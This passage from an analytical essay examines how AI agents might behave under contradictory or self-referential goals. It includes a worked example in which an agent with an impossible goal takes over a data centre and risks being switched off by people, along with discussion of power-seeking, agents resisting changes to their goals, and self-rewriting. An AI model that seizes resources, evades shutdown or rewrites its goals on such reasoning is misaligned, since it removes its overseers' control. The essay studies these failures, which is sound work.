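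Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%. Being confident that you will is a reason to doubt the claim, and being confident that you won't is a reason to believe it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

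We can turn the statement into a daily goal, "have a price below 80 cents". The proportion of successful days will keep returning to about 80%, and no efficient method can exploit a pattern in which days succeed. But the calculation is deterministic, so rerunning it would produce the same successes and failures.

### A language that contains its own probabilities

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found a partial way around Tarski's theorem about truth predicates. They showed that a language can contain a function P for the probabilities an agent assigns to the sentences of that same language, provided that the agent's knowledge of P is slightly imprecise.

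The agent's knowledge of its own probabilities must be imprecise, because exact knowledge leads to a contradiction when a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, an agent that knows its probabilities exactly is certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is not below 1, and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

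The authors therefore require something weaker. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent knows each of its probabilities to any precision we like, but not always exactly. If H is equivalent to "P(H) is below 0.3", then P(H) is 0.3. The agent is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but gives only a 30% chance that it is below 0.3. P(G) is 1, so the agent is certain that P(G) is slightly below 1. This is wrong, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

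The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which shows that such a P exists without giving a way to calculate it. The later post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes one that a computer can approximate with guesses that eventually settle. Its method limits how much the underlying formal theory can prove about P, and the post compares this to the rule of "playing chicken" with proofs.

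*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead extends Kripke's method, so a sentence may have no exact probability. The theory might establish only that the sentence's probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive, which gives an agent no expected utility to maximise.

### What "half achieved" could mean

Most of these results concern conditions of the form "this happens if and only if its probability is below p". On any one occasion, the agent either presses or doesn't, and the price is either below 80 cents or not. "Fail at this goal" differs because its condition, S ↔ ¬S, concerns success itself rather than its probability.

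In ordinary probability theory, the condition S ↔ ¬S has probability 0 whatever the probability of S is. Giving S a probability of ½ solves the equation s = 1 − s, where s is the probability of S, but this only makes S and ¬S equally likely. Heads and tails are also equally likely when a fair coin is tossed, yet no toss makes "heads if and only if tails" true. The equation is therefore only part of what the goal requires.

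Suppose a company pays a bonus whenever an agent achieves the goal "fail at this goal", and tosses a coin to decide each case. After a thousand cases, the company has recorded about 500 successes and 500 failures. But every entry is wrong by the goal's own condition, because each recorded success should be a failure and vice versa.

Treating ½ as a degree of success does not work. Someone who paints half a fence has partly achieved the goal of painting it, but "fail at this goal" has no parts that the agent could finish separately. Nor can ½ simply measure the agent's uncertainty, because the agent may know everything it did and everything that happened as a result and still have no verdict on whether it achieved the goal.

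*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) suggests a clearer meaning for such probabilities. In the revision theory of Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, we start with a guess about which sentences are true, use it to re-evaluate them, and repeat. The probability of a sentence is then how often it comes out true. If we apply this to goals, "fail at this goal" alternates between achieved and failed, so its probability of being achieved is ½. "Achieve this goal" keeps whichever verdict it started with. The ½ for the first goal describes the results of repeated evaluation, and nothing the agent does can change it.

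### "This goal is not achieved to degree 1"

Degrees of success also allow a new paradox. Suppose the goal is that this goal is not achieved to degree 1. If its degree is 1, the condition is false, so the degree should be 0. If its degree is anything less, including ½, the condition is completely true, so the degree should be 1. No degree is consistent with this rule, because the required degree jumps from 1 to 0 when the actual degree reaches 1. The reply that the liar sentence is neither true nor false fails in much the same way.

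The definitions in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* avoid this by letting the claim "the degree is 1" be true to a degree too. If the real degree is s, that claim is true to degree s, so the goal's rule is 1 − s and the solution is ½ again. But a designer could object that when the degree is ½, "the degree is 1" is completely false.

We can try to meet the objection with a stricter test, in which the condition holds to degree n(1 − s), capped at 1. The larger n is, the more quickly the condition becomes fully true as s drops below 1. The solution is s = n/(n + 1), which is ½ for n = 1, 0.9 for n = 9 and 0.99 for n = 99. Each of these rules has a solution, but the exact test they approach as n grows has none.

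Reflective oracles avoid the problem because they don't reveal whether a probability exactly equals a threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1, and outputs 1 if the answer is "below". The only consistent result is that the oracle always answers "below" and the program always outputs 1. The program's probability then equals the threshold, a case in which the oracle is allowed to give either answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a search that narrows down a probability through repeated queries at different thresholds, but it reaches the exact value only in the limit. The probability function P also leaves the agent unable to tell 1 from a value just below it.

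All these methods avoid the paradox by giving up exact tests. An engineer who stores degrees of success in a file can still write an exact test in one line, and the recorded result will switch between 0 and 1 on every run.

### What the agent would do

An agent that maximises its degree of success has no reason to prefer one action over another under "fail at this goal", since every action gives ½. Under "press and fail at this goal", pressing gives ½ and not pressing gives 0, so the agent presses. This settles a choice that gaps and gluts left open, but only by assuming that a paradoxical result is worth half as much as a real success.

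That assumption can lead to bad choices. Suppose the goal is "win the draw, or press and fail at this goal", and the agent can either enter a draw with a 40% chance of winning or press the button. Entering the draw has an expected degree of 0.4 and pressing has a degree of ½, so the agent presses. It gives up a 40% chance of undisputed success for a result that nobody can interpret. On Kripke's theory, pressing has no chance of achieving the goal, so an agent that cares only about definite success would enter the draw.

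Randomising doesn't help with "fail at this goal", because the goal's condition doesn't depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If both actions score ½, the rule for agents with reflective oracles allows the agent to always press, never press or choose at random.

Randomising helps when someone else responds to the agent's odds. Suppose an agent with two possible actions wants to avoid doing what a forecaster expects, and the forecaster knows the odds and guesses the likelier action. If the agent takes the first action with probability r, its chance of success is the smaller of r and 1 − r. A predictable agent always fails, while one that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time, unless the forecaster can also predict the coin.

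## Indifference, arbitrary choice and the pursuit of remote chances

No action can satisfy a plainly contradictory goal such as "press and do not press", not even tossing a coin to decide, so every action has an expected utility of 0. The utility is constant, meaning that every outcome has the same value. An agent that maximises expected utility may therefore choose any action.

### What settles a tie

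Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats a system with constant utility as not really pursuing anything, and doubts that we should call it an agent. This is a little hasty for a machine with a contradictory goal, because an engineer could find a satisfaction condition in its files, which she would not find in a machine with no goal. But both machines are indifferent between all outcomes, so their expected utilities give them no reason to behave differently from each other.

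When several options are equally good, something other than utility has to determine the action. A program that takes the first of them will always take the one its programmer listed first. Tarsney defines the agents in his model as choosing at random between tied options. Habit could also settle the choice. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that an agent can act with no goal in mind, and *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* mentions a twitching robot while arguing that even a good reasoner need not have preferences over outcomes.

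Two equally indifferent robots that choose at random can behave very differently, depending on what they choose among. A workshop robot that picks a new movement every second will twitch, while one that picks from a list of complete plans may build a boat and then stop.

However, an observer can learn something from random behaviour. *Agents that don't become maximisers* points out that an expected-utility maximiser can accept a random choice among all its options only if every option is acceptable. The random choice is worth the average of the options, which equals the highest value only when all the options are equally good.

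An indifferent agent can still do harm. If its utility is constant, it has no reason to stop people switching it off or to leave the switch alone. Suppose it chooses uniformly at random from 1,000 actions, one of which starts a fire. After 1,000 choices, the chance that it has started at least one fire is about 63%.

Even a very weak secondary preference would settle the tie, and would then determine everything the agent did. Suppose a designer subtracts a millionth of a point for each unit of electricity the agent uses. Under an ordinary goal, this penalty would hardly ever change a decision. Under "press and do not press", the penalty is the only part of the score that varies between actions, so the agent uses as little electricity as it can. If the designer had instead added a tiny bonus for collecting data, the agent would collect data for as long as it could.

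### No score is different from a score of zero

Under the liar-like goal "fail at this goal", no action has a score. Under "press and fail at this goal", not pressing is a definite failure and scores 0, but pressing has no score because it can't consistently be judged a success or a failure.

The two actions are not tied. If they were, the designer could make leaving the button alone the better choice by adding a bonus of 0.3 for it. But we have no more reason to rank 0.3 above an undefined score than to rank 0 above it. People may face choices like this too. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who could become an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher. On some views, neither career is better, but they are not equally good either.

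In software, the difference can have odd effects. Many programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results that have no numerical answer, and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something comes out false. Here is a common way to pick the best option:

```python
best = options[0]
for option in options[1:]:
    if score(option) > score(best):
        best = option
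```

If pressing scores NaN, the agent takes whichever action is first in the list, because "0 > NaN" and "NaN > 0" are both false. The bonus of 0.3 makes no difference. The program can even miss a guaranteed success. Under "press or fail at this goal", pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores NaN, but the agent does not press if "don't press" is first in the list.

A more careful designer would decide in advance how to handle undefined scores. These are some of the options for "press and fail at this goal":

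| Design | What the agent does | Is the goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat undefined as 0 | Follows its tie-breaking rule | Depends on the rule |
| Stop with an error | Makes no choice, so it does not press | No |
| Keep searching for a score | Never finishes, so it does not press | No |
| Rank undefined above failure | Presses | No consistent verdict |
| Rank undefined below failure | Does not press | No |

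Stopping with an error doesn't avoid the choice, because an agent that has crashed has not pressed the button. Here the result is an ordinary failure, but if the goal were "leave the button alone and fail at this goal", crashing would produce the paradox. The same is true of endless searching.

Treating undefined as 0 means the agent always has numbers to compare. But it also records every paradoxical result as a failure, even though pressing and failing should count as success under this goal. The designer has to accept that the score is only a way to choose actions, not a correct measure of whether the goal was met.

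Undefined scores also spread to other actions. Suppose that when the robot tries to leave the button alone, there is one chance in a thousand that its arm slips and presses it. The expected utility of trying to leave the button alone is then 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × undefined, which is undefined. Neither option then has a score, nor would any other action that might end in a slip.

This problem also arises in ethics, usually because of infinities. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that an option with some chance of an infinitely good outcome and some chance of an infinitely bad one has no defined expected value. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* argues that our evidence may leave the expected value of humanity's future undefined. Moral views that rely on expected value alone would then imply that no real option is ever better than another.

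*Moral Uncertainty* describes one remedy for moral theories that leave some options unranked, which is to fill the gaps with every permitted number and prefer one option to another only if it comes out ahead every time. For the robot, we can give the paradoxical result a value v anywhere from 0 to 1. Pressing is then worth v and trying not to press is worth 0.001v, so pressing is better unless v is 0, when they tie. That exception stops the rule from preferring pressing, although a slightly weaker rule, which requires only that an option never be worse and sometimes be better, would favour it. The chance of a slip no longer makes every comparison impossible. But this range assumes that a paradox can't be worse than failure, and if v could also be negative, neither rule would give a recommendation.

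### Aiming at a contradiction and believing one

The classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction is known as explosion. Let S be "the goal is achieved", and suppose an agent believes both S and not-S. It can reason like this:

1. S.
2. S, or pressing the button is the best action. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true part.)
3. Not-S.
4. So pressing the button is the best action. (Line 3 rules out the first half of line 2.)

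The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. The argument works equally well for "leaving the button alone is the best action" or a claim about tomorrow's weather.

An agent that only aims at a contradiction, without believing one, does not face this danger. If its goal is "press and do not press", the contradiction is part of a description of what it wants, and it doesn't have to believe that anything fits the description. Similarly, an architect whose client asks for a round square room can explain why it is impossible and still design the other rooms.

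The danger comes from giving the agent the rule that a goal is achieved exactly when its condition is true. For "press and do not press", the rule only lets the agent infer that it will fail. For "fail at this goal", the rule makes the agent believe that it achieves the goal if and only if it does not. The agent can derive a contradiction from this belief, and from the contradiction it can derive every possible recommendation. What it does then depends on which recommendation it derives first. This is worse than a spurious proof, because the conclusion of a spurious proof is at least true.

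"Press and fail at this goal" lies in between. The rule gives "S if and only if I press and not-S", which is consistent only if the agent does not press. So before considering whether to press, the agent can prove that it won't. As in the five-and-ten problem, it can then also prove "if I press, I get a million", because the condition is false. If it presses for that reason and then notices that it has pressed, its beliefs become inconsistent, which affects its reasoning about more than the button.

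Paraconsistent logics prevent explosion, in many cases by rejecting the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical use for them in computers that reason from large databases, which often contain conflicting entries. Engineers can't delete all the contradictions first, because no general algorithm can find them. Physicists seem to have reasoned in a similar way about Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons orbit without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons must radiate, but physicists didn't conclude from this contradiction that every claim about electrons was true.

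With such a logic, the agent could believe both S and not-S and still plan its route across the room sensibly. But the logic wouldn't help it decide whether to press the button. A simpler precaution is to keep the rule about achievement out of the agent's beliefs and to check each goal for consistent verdicts before applying the rule.

### One chance in a billion

So far, the agent has been certain that a contradictory goal will fail. A real agent might have made a mistake in its reasoning or misunderstood the goal, so it may keep some residual credence, a small probability that the goal can be achieved. If nothing else matters to the agent, it will choose the action most likely to succeed, however small the probability. It will prefer two chances in a billion to one, because expected utility has no threshold below which differences are ignored.

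To show how an agent could work on an impossible goal, Armstrong gives the example of constructing a disproof of modus ponens within classical logic. (Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q".) Armstrong calls this a perfectly fine goal for an intelligent agent, which would quickly realise that it amounts to proving that classical logic is inconsistent. Such a disproof exists only if classical logic is inconsistent. In that case every statement has a proof, so the agent can construct the disproof once it finds one contradiction.

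The agent can now generate proofs one by one and check whether any ends in a contradiction. Armstrong adds that mathematicians have occasionally attempted the same task. In 2011, for instance, Edward Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but withdrew it within days after Terence Tao and others found an error. Logicians have good proofs that basic classical logic is consistent, so an agent with Armstrong's goal would have to doubt those. An agent looking for a contradiction in its own stronger system has more reason to continue, because that system, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency.

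Suppose the agent has no other goal and gives these estimates:

- If it does nothing, its chance of success is 0.
- If it searches with its own computer, its chance is one in a billion.
- If it takes over a data centre and searches with that, its chance is two in a billion.

The agent will take over the data centre. Suppose there is a probability q that people catch the agent and switch it off before it can start searching. Taking over the data centre then has an expected utility of (1 − q) × 2 in a billion, which is more than 1 in a billion as long as q is below ½. The agent would therefore accept a 49% risk of its own destruction. Dividing all the chances of success by a trillion wouldn't change this, because only their ratio matters.

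The agent also has no natural stopping point. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) cites Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet into computing resources. That machine would be finished once it had a proof, but the agent looking for a disproof of modus ponens will never finish if classical logic is consistent.

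Constant utility is an exception to formal results about resource-seeking. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" is defined by comparing each function with the versions produced by swapping its rewards between states. Swapping rewards leaves a constant function unchanged, and every course of action is optimal under it, so it creates no tendency to keep options open or to close them.

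Tarsney assumes that constant utility has probability zero, and he shows that even a slight preference between outcomes can lead an agent to seek power. In one of his definitions, a position is more powerful than another if the agent could still produce every mixture of outcomes available in the other and also shift each mixture slightly in any direction. An agent with a slight preference can use this extra freedom to move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it will choose the more powerful position even at some small risk. Tarsney concedes that real options rarely compare so neatly, because most actions close off some possibilities.

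Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, makes a parallel argument about morality. Ross argues that we should reject, as a basis for action, any ethical theory that implies no action is better or worse than any other, however probable that theory is. By the same reasoning, an agent that is almost certain its goal is hopeless would act on the small chance that it is not.

With a contradictory goal, the agent doesn't need Ross's principle, because the hopeless cases add 0 to the score of every action. A liar-like goal can require it. Suppose an agent with the goal "press and fail at this goal" gives 1% credence to Tarski's levels, under which pressing achieves a version of the goal, and 99% to Kripke's theory, under which pressing has no verdict. The expected utility of pressing is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × undefined, which is undefined. The agent can act on the 1% only if it sets the other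 99% aside, as Ross's principle recommends. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, objects that the principle conflicts with more plausible ones and leads to preference cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Why the agent might still do nothing

One reply is that a contradiction should be assigned a probability of exactly zero. Standard probability theory requires this, and an agent that knew all the logical consequences of its beliefs would do it. More computers can't raise a probability of zero, so the agent's options are tied again.

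MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject zero credence in a different setting, that of extreme moral theories such as an absolute ban on lying. They think these theories are wrong but deserve some credence, because we can easily imagine evidence for them. For example, all our intellectual peers might come to accept such a theory after long reflection. This argument doesn't carry over directly to contradictions, since it is hard to see what could be evidence that a number is both even and odd.

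Evidence could show that a goal the agent considers contradictory is not. If the agent relied on a 10,000-line proof that its goal was impossible, someone might find a mistake in the proof. The agent can therefore assign zero probability to "this number is both even and odd" while assigning a small positive probability to "I have wrongly classified this goal as impossible". For a goal as short as "press and do not press", even the second probability might reasonably be zero, or at least too small for the agent's software to represent.

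Another reply is that the remote chances exist but cancel out. If arithmetic were so wrong that the number of apples on a table could be both even and odd, we would have no idea whether computers would help bring this about, and sitting still might work just as well. An agent that gave every action the same one-in-a-billion chance of success would again be indifferent between them.

This is more convincing for apples than for Armstrong's example. A disproof of modus ponens would be a string of symbols, and an agent with more computers can examine more strings, but finding a contradiction in arithmetic wouldn't obviously do anything to the apples. Even with apples, the cancellation has to be exact, because an advantage of one in a trillion would break the tie. The agent might also reason that it should keep operating and learn more, since it could still choose to sit still later. But that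 reasoning is inconclusive if the agent has no idea whether waiting would spoil its chance.

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that most agents care about more than one thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful for an agent's goal therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue power. Gallow similarly observes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that a billion dollars would be useful to him, but trying to get it would take too much time and might not work.

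A penalty has an especially large effect when the possible gain is tiny. Suppose the agent looking for a disproof of modus ponens also loses a millionth of a point for each data centre it takes over. The first one adds only a billionth to its chance of success, so it takes none and searches with its own computer. If the penalty is instead one ten-billionth of a point, and each additional data centre adds half as much to its chance as the one before, the agent takes four, because the fifth would be worth less than the penalty.

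But Gallow also points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that costs are high or low without assuming something about the agent's desires. An agent that cares only about its impossible goal doesn't count harm to other people as a cost, but it does count delay if delay matters to the goal. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would waste its time. Likewise, if the disproof has to be ready in ten minutes, a data centre that takes an hour to acquire is useless.

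An impossible instruction doesn't remove an agent's other goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused because of the harm this would cause. Its response reflected aims that the instruction had left out, although it was only an answer to a question, and curing cancer isn't a contradictory goal.

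An impossible goal therefore isn't enough to make an agent idle, and it isn't enough to make it seek resources. The result depends on further assumptions:

| Assumptions about an agent with a contradictory goal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Every action has no chance of success, and nothing else matters to the agent | Whatever its tie-breaking rule or habits select |
| Every action has no chance of success, and activity has a small cost | As little as possible |
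| Every action has the same tiny chance of success, and nothing else matters | Whatever its tie-breaking rule or habits select |
| Resources increase a tiny chance of success, and nothing else matters | Gathers resources, even at considerable risk to itself |
| Resources increase a tiny chance of success, but cost more than the increase is worth | Leaves them alone, and may keep trying with what it has |

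The table treats the goal as fixed. An agent that could reinterpret its goal or replace it would have other options.

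## Reinterpreting, dropping or rewriting the goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* includes the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has none. A household robot in this position could bring the lemonade because it guesses that the person just wants a cold drink. It could also give up on the juice, or edit its own files so that its goal becomes serving lemonade.

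An agent with a defective goal can reinterpret it, treating the words as poor evidence of what their author meant. It can also drop the goal as impossible, or rewrite it and hold a different goal afterwards. These responses are hard to tell apart by watching the agent. A robot that presses the button after receiving the goal "press and fail at this goal" may have done any of the three, since even a robot that dropped the goal could press for some other reason.

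### Goals stated in a mistaken model of the world

Some goals need reinterpreting even though their logic is sound. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or ontology. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use its goal to judge which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can make plans.

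De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function for the old model, and let φ convert each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities for several old states. The agent can then score a new state by converting it with φ and applying U. The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled, and to be as close as possible to a one-to-one match. His program searches for two conversions, one in each direction, that let each model predict what the other predicts.

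He tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can detect when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. Only the right-hand square kept a utility of 1, so the agent should still go to the right end. de Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected. He admits that the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models.

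Translation works here because both models describe the same corridor, and the right end looks the same in both. With a liar-like goal, the agent's model of the world may already be perfect, and improving it wouldn't help because the fault is in the goal.

### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky's idea of "rescuing the utility function" applies to people as well as machines. If people valued warmth for its own sake, and physicists then proved that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some might despair because there was "really" no heat. Yudkowsky recommends that they feel about the moving particles as they used to feel about heat, since warm water is still as warm as before. He offers this as advice and doesn't predict that every agent will follow it.

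Yudkowsky accepts that consistency alone can't justify the advice. Someone who is confused about heat could stop caring about warmth or start valuing the motion of particles. Both outcomes are consistent, and a person who had reached either would not want to switch to the other. He appeals instead to the intuitions of people who are still confused. He thinks they will find it unreasonable to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

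Arbital also describes a way to "rewind". Suppose people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided caloric was what made warm things good. Once physicists refuted the theory, these people could go back to their original feelings about warmth and work out what those feelings apply to. This would be more sensible than looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity.

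### Two repairs that demand opposite actions

An agent might repair a liar-like goal by replacing it with the closest goal that makes sense. Suppose file 7 contains "see to it that the goal in file 7 is not achieved", and the agent suspects a typing error. File 6 contains "press the button" and file 8 contains "leave the button alone". If the author meant file 6, the agent should leave the button alone. If the author meant file 8, it should press the button. Both repairs change one digit by one, so the agent can't use closeness to choose between them.

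Comparing the goals' conditions instead of their wording doesn't help. For "fail at this goal", the condition ¬S is 1 when S is 0, and 0 when S is 1, whichever action the agent takes. A repair has to give each action exactly one consistent verdict. For pressing, the designer can do this by changing the 0 to a 1, which makes pressing a success, or the 1 to a 0, which makes it a failure. The same choice arises for not pressing, so there are four repairs with two changes each:

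| Repaired goal | If the agent presses | If it does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Achieved | Failed |
| Do not press | Failed | Achieved |
| Do anything | Achieved | Achieved |
| Do the impossible | Failed | Failed |

By this measure, "fail at this goal" is equally close to every ordinary goal about the button. De Blanc's rule about labels would narrow the choice to the last two repairs in the table. The original goal doesn't mention the button, so swapping the labels "press" and "do not press" leaves it unchanged. A method that ignores labels must therefore treat the two actions alike, and only those two repairs do. But both give constant utility, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

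"Press and fail at this goal" is easier to repair. Removing the second requirement leaves "press", while removing the first leaves a paradox. If we instead look for the repair that changes the goal's condition least, "press" ties with a goal that always fails. Pressing is at least as good as not pressing under either repair, so the agent can press without knowing which repair is right.

Evidence from outside the goal's text can help more than any measure of closeness. If a log shows that file 7 held an ordinary goal until someone accidentally overwrote it with the paradoxical one, the agent can restore the old goal from a backup. This kind of rewinding works only if there was a sensible goal to go back to, and there may be none if a logician wrote the paradox on purpose.

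### Giving up on impossible goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, state their definition of a persistent goal p. Slightly simplified, it is:

CHOOSE(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(always ¬p), ¬CHOOSE(LATER p))

The agent believes that p is not true now and has chosen that p will become true later. It cannot give up that choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

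In this theory, agents can choose only among futures they consider possible, so an agent that recognises "press and do not press" as a contradiction can't adopt it as a persistent goal. If the agent notices the contradiction only after adopting the goal, it has to drop the goal.

The rule gives no such clear answer for "fail at this goal". On Kripke's theory, the goal is neither achieved nor unachieved, so the agent shouldn't believe that it is unachieved. The goal therefore doesn't meet the second part of the definition, and it never becomes a persistent goal that the agent could drop. On a glut theory, the agent believes that the goal is both achieved and unachieved, so it could stop on the grounds that it has succeeded.

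Belief is also all-or-nothing in this theory. An agent that sees a one-in-a-billion chance of success doesn't believe success is impossible, so it has to keep trying. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (belief, desire and intention), call this kind of agent "fanatically committed". They contrast it with an agent that may also drop a goal when some other specified condition holds. For example, a designer could let the agent give up when its chance of success falls below one in a million.

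Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent persists with a goal forever. Creel and colleagues discuss Munindar Singh's criticism of this assumption. If an agent is always right when it believes it has succeeded, and never comes to believe that its goal is impossible, the assumption implies that the goal will come true even if the agent does nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent with an impossible goal must eventually recognise that the goal is impossible, provided it is never wrong about having succeeded. But a real program need not recognise this, and could search for a disproof of modus ponens for as long as it has power.

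Dropping a persistent goal is useful when the agent has other goals. The household robot, for example, can return to the washing-up. If "press and do not press" is an agent's only final goal, deleting it leaves the agent as indifferent as it was before.

### Relaxing as few requirements as possible

A planning program given an unsolvable task produces no plan, so, as *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) points out, engineers have no output to inspect for mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a 2010 proposal by Göbelbecker and colleagues to have the program find an "excuse", a change to the task that would make it solvable. For example, a delivery robot might report that it could deliver the parcel if it had a key to the front door.

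In traffic, there may be no time for anyone to change the task. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) considers a self-driving car that must give way to an ambulance, stay on its side of the double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. In a partly blocked lane, it may be unable to do all three. A standard controller then finds no solution and stops the car, which may block the ambulance. The paper cites reports of similar incidents involving robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin.

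Their method keeps some requirements strict, such as the car's physical limits, and gives each of the others an allowance δ for how far the car may fall short of it. The program looks for a plan that minimizes the sum of the allowances. Several plans may tie. For example, a car that needs another 30 cm of space could cross the line by 30 cm, pass 30 cm too close to a parked van, or do 15 cm of each. Wu and Lyu therefore add a second stage that compares the consequences of such plans, including the risk to other road users, and identifies the best trade-offs.

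Designers can also rank the requirements in advance. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* with a car that can pass a broken-down vehicle only by leaving its lane. Under their ranking, the worst path causes a collision. The best path goes around the vehicle and returns to the lane, and it ranks above a path that makes more progress but never returns.

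An agent could make "press and do not press" satisfiable by dropping either half. The two changes are equally small but require opposite actions. Ranking the requirements would determine which one to drop, but then the designer's ranking would decide the action, not the goal itself. "Fail at this goal" has only one requirement, so dropping it leaves nothing to pursue. Nor can the agent nearly meet it, as it could nearly meet a distance target by falling 15 cm short.

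A planner that relaxes a requirement hasn't necessarily changed its goals. Once the road is clear, the smallest sum of allowances is zero again and every requirement applies. The sum can never reach zero for "press and do not press", because no action satisfies both requirements.

### Would an advanced AI repair itself?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would fix serious incoherence in its own design. He is responding to scenarios in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical. His argument goes roughly as follows:

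1. In these scenarios, the AI treats the conclusions of its own reasoning as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
2. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible. It would know, for example, that some of its concepts are vague and that it sometimes has to cut a search short.
3. It would therefore have to act as if it were infallible while knowing that it is not.
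4. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction.
5. So the AI would redesign itself to take as much context as possible into account, and would protect the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions.

He concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this type would make itself safe.

On LessWrong, where Loosemore posted a longer version, he complained that some critics were changing the subject. He argued that the scenarios are meant to show that an AI would go wrong even if its engineers tried to prevent it, so critics could not object that engineers might leave out his safeguard. A commenter replied that the scenarios are only illustrations. Designers can probably prevent any particular failure, but nobody can think of all the many kinds in advance. The commenter acknowledged that Loosemore was making a broader claim, that certain features of AI would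 tend to make it careful.

Loosemore also quotes an earlier warning from Yudkowsky against imagining an AI as a ghost that reads its own code and corrects the programmer's mistakes. Yudkowsky thought code for checking the programmers' intentions was a very good idea but could also go wrong. An AI that maximised its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this without first asking their permission. He seems to have in mind an AI with a strict rule to ask first, which would forbid the rewiring, whereas Yudkowsky seems to mean one that maximises satisfaction and so might have reason to do it.

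Loosemore's argument is weak where it infers a faulty goal from fallible reasoning. An AI that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to check whether the drip produces the most happiness as its code defines happiness, but no reason to replace that definition with the one its programmers had in mind, unless it already cares about their intentions. It can believe that they made a mistake and still follow the coded definition without contradicting itself.

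A liar-like goal is itself incoherent, and a capable agent would probably notice this. If the agent also has other goals, it has a reason to stop the contradiction from spreading through its beliefs and spoiling its plans. But repairing the goal might not make the agent safer, because replacing "fail at this goal" with "press", "do not press" or "start a fire" would restore consistency equally well.

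### Why agents usually protect their goals

Many researchers expect advanced agents to resist changes to their final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates the reason with an AI that maximises paperclips and considers switching to protecting ecosystems. When the AI compares the two goals, it still judges them by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its current goal will usually produce more.

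There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy paperclips unless the maximiser changes its goal. If it agrees, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser then changes its goal, because this leads to more paperclips.

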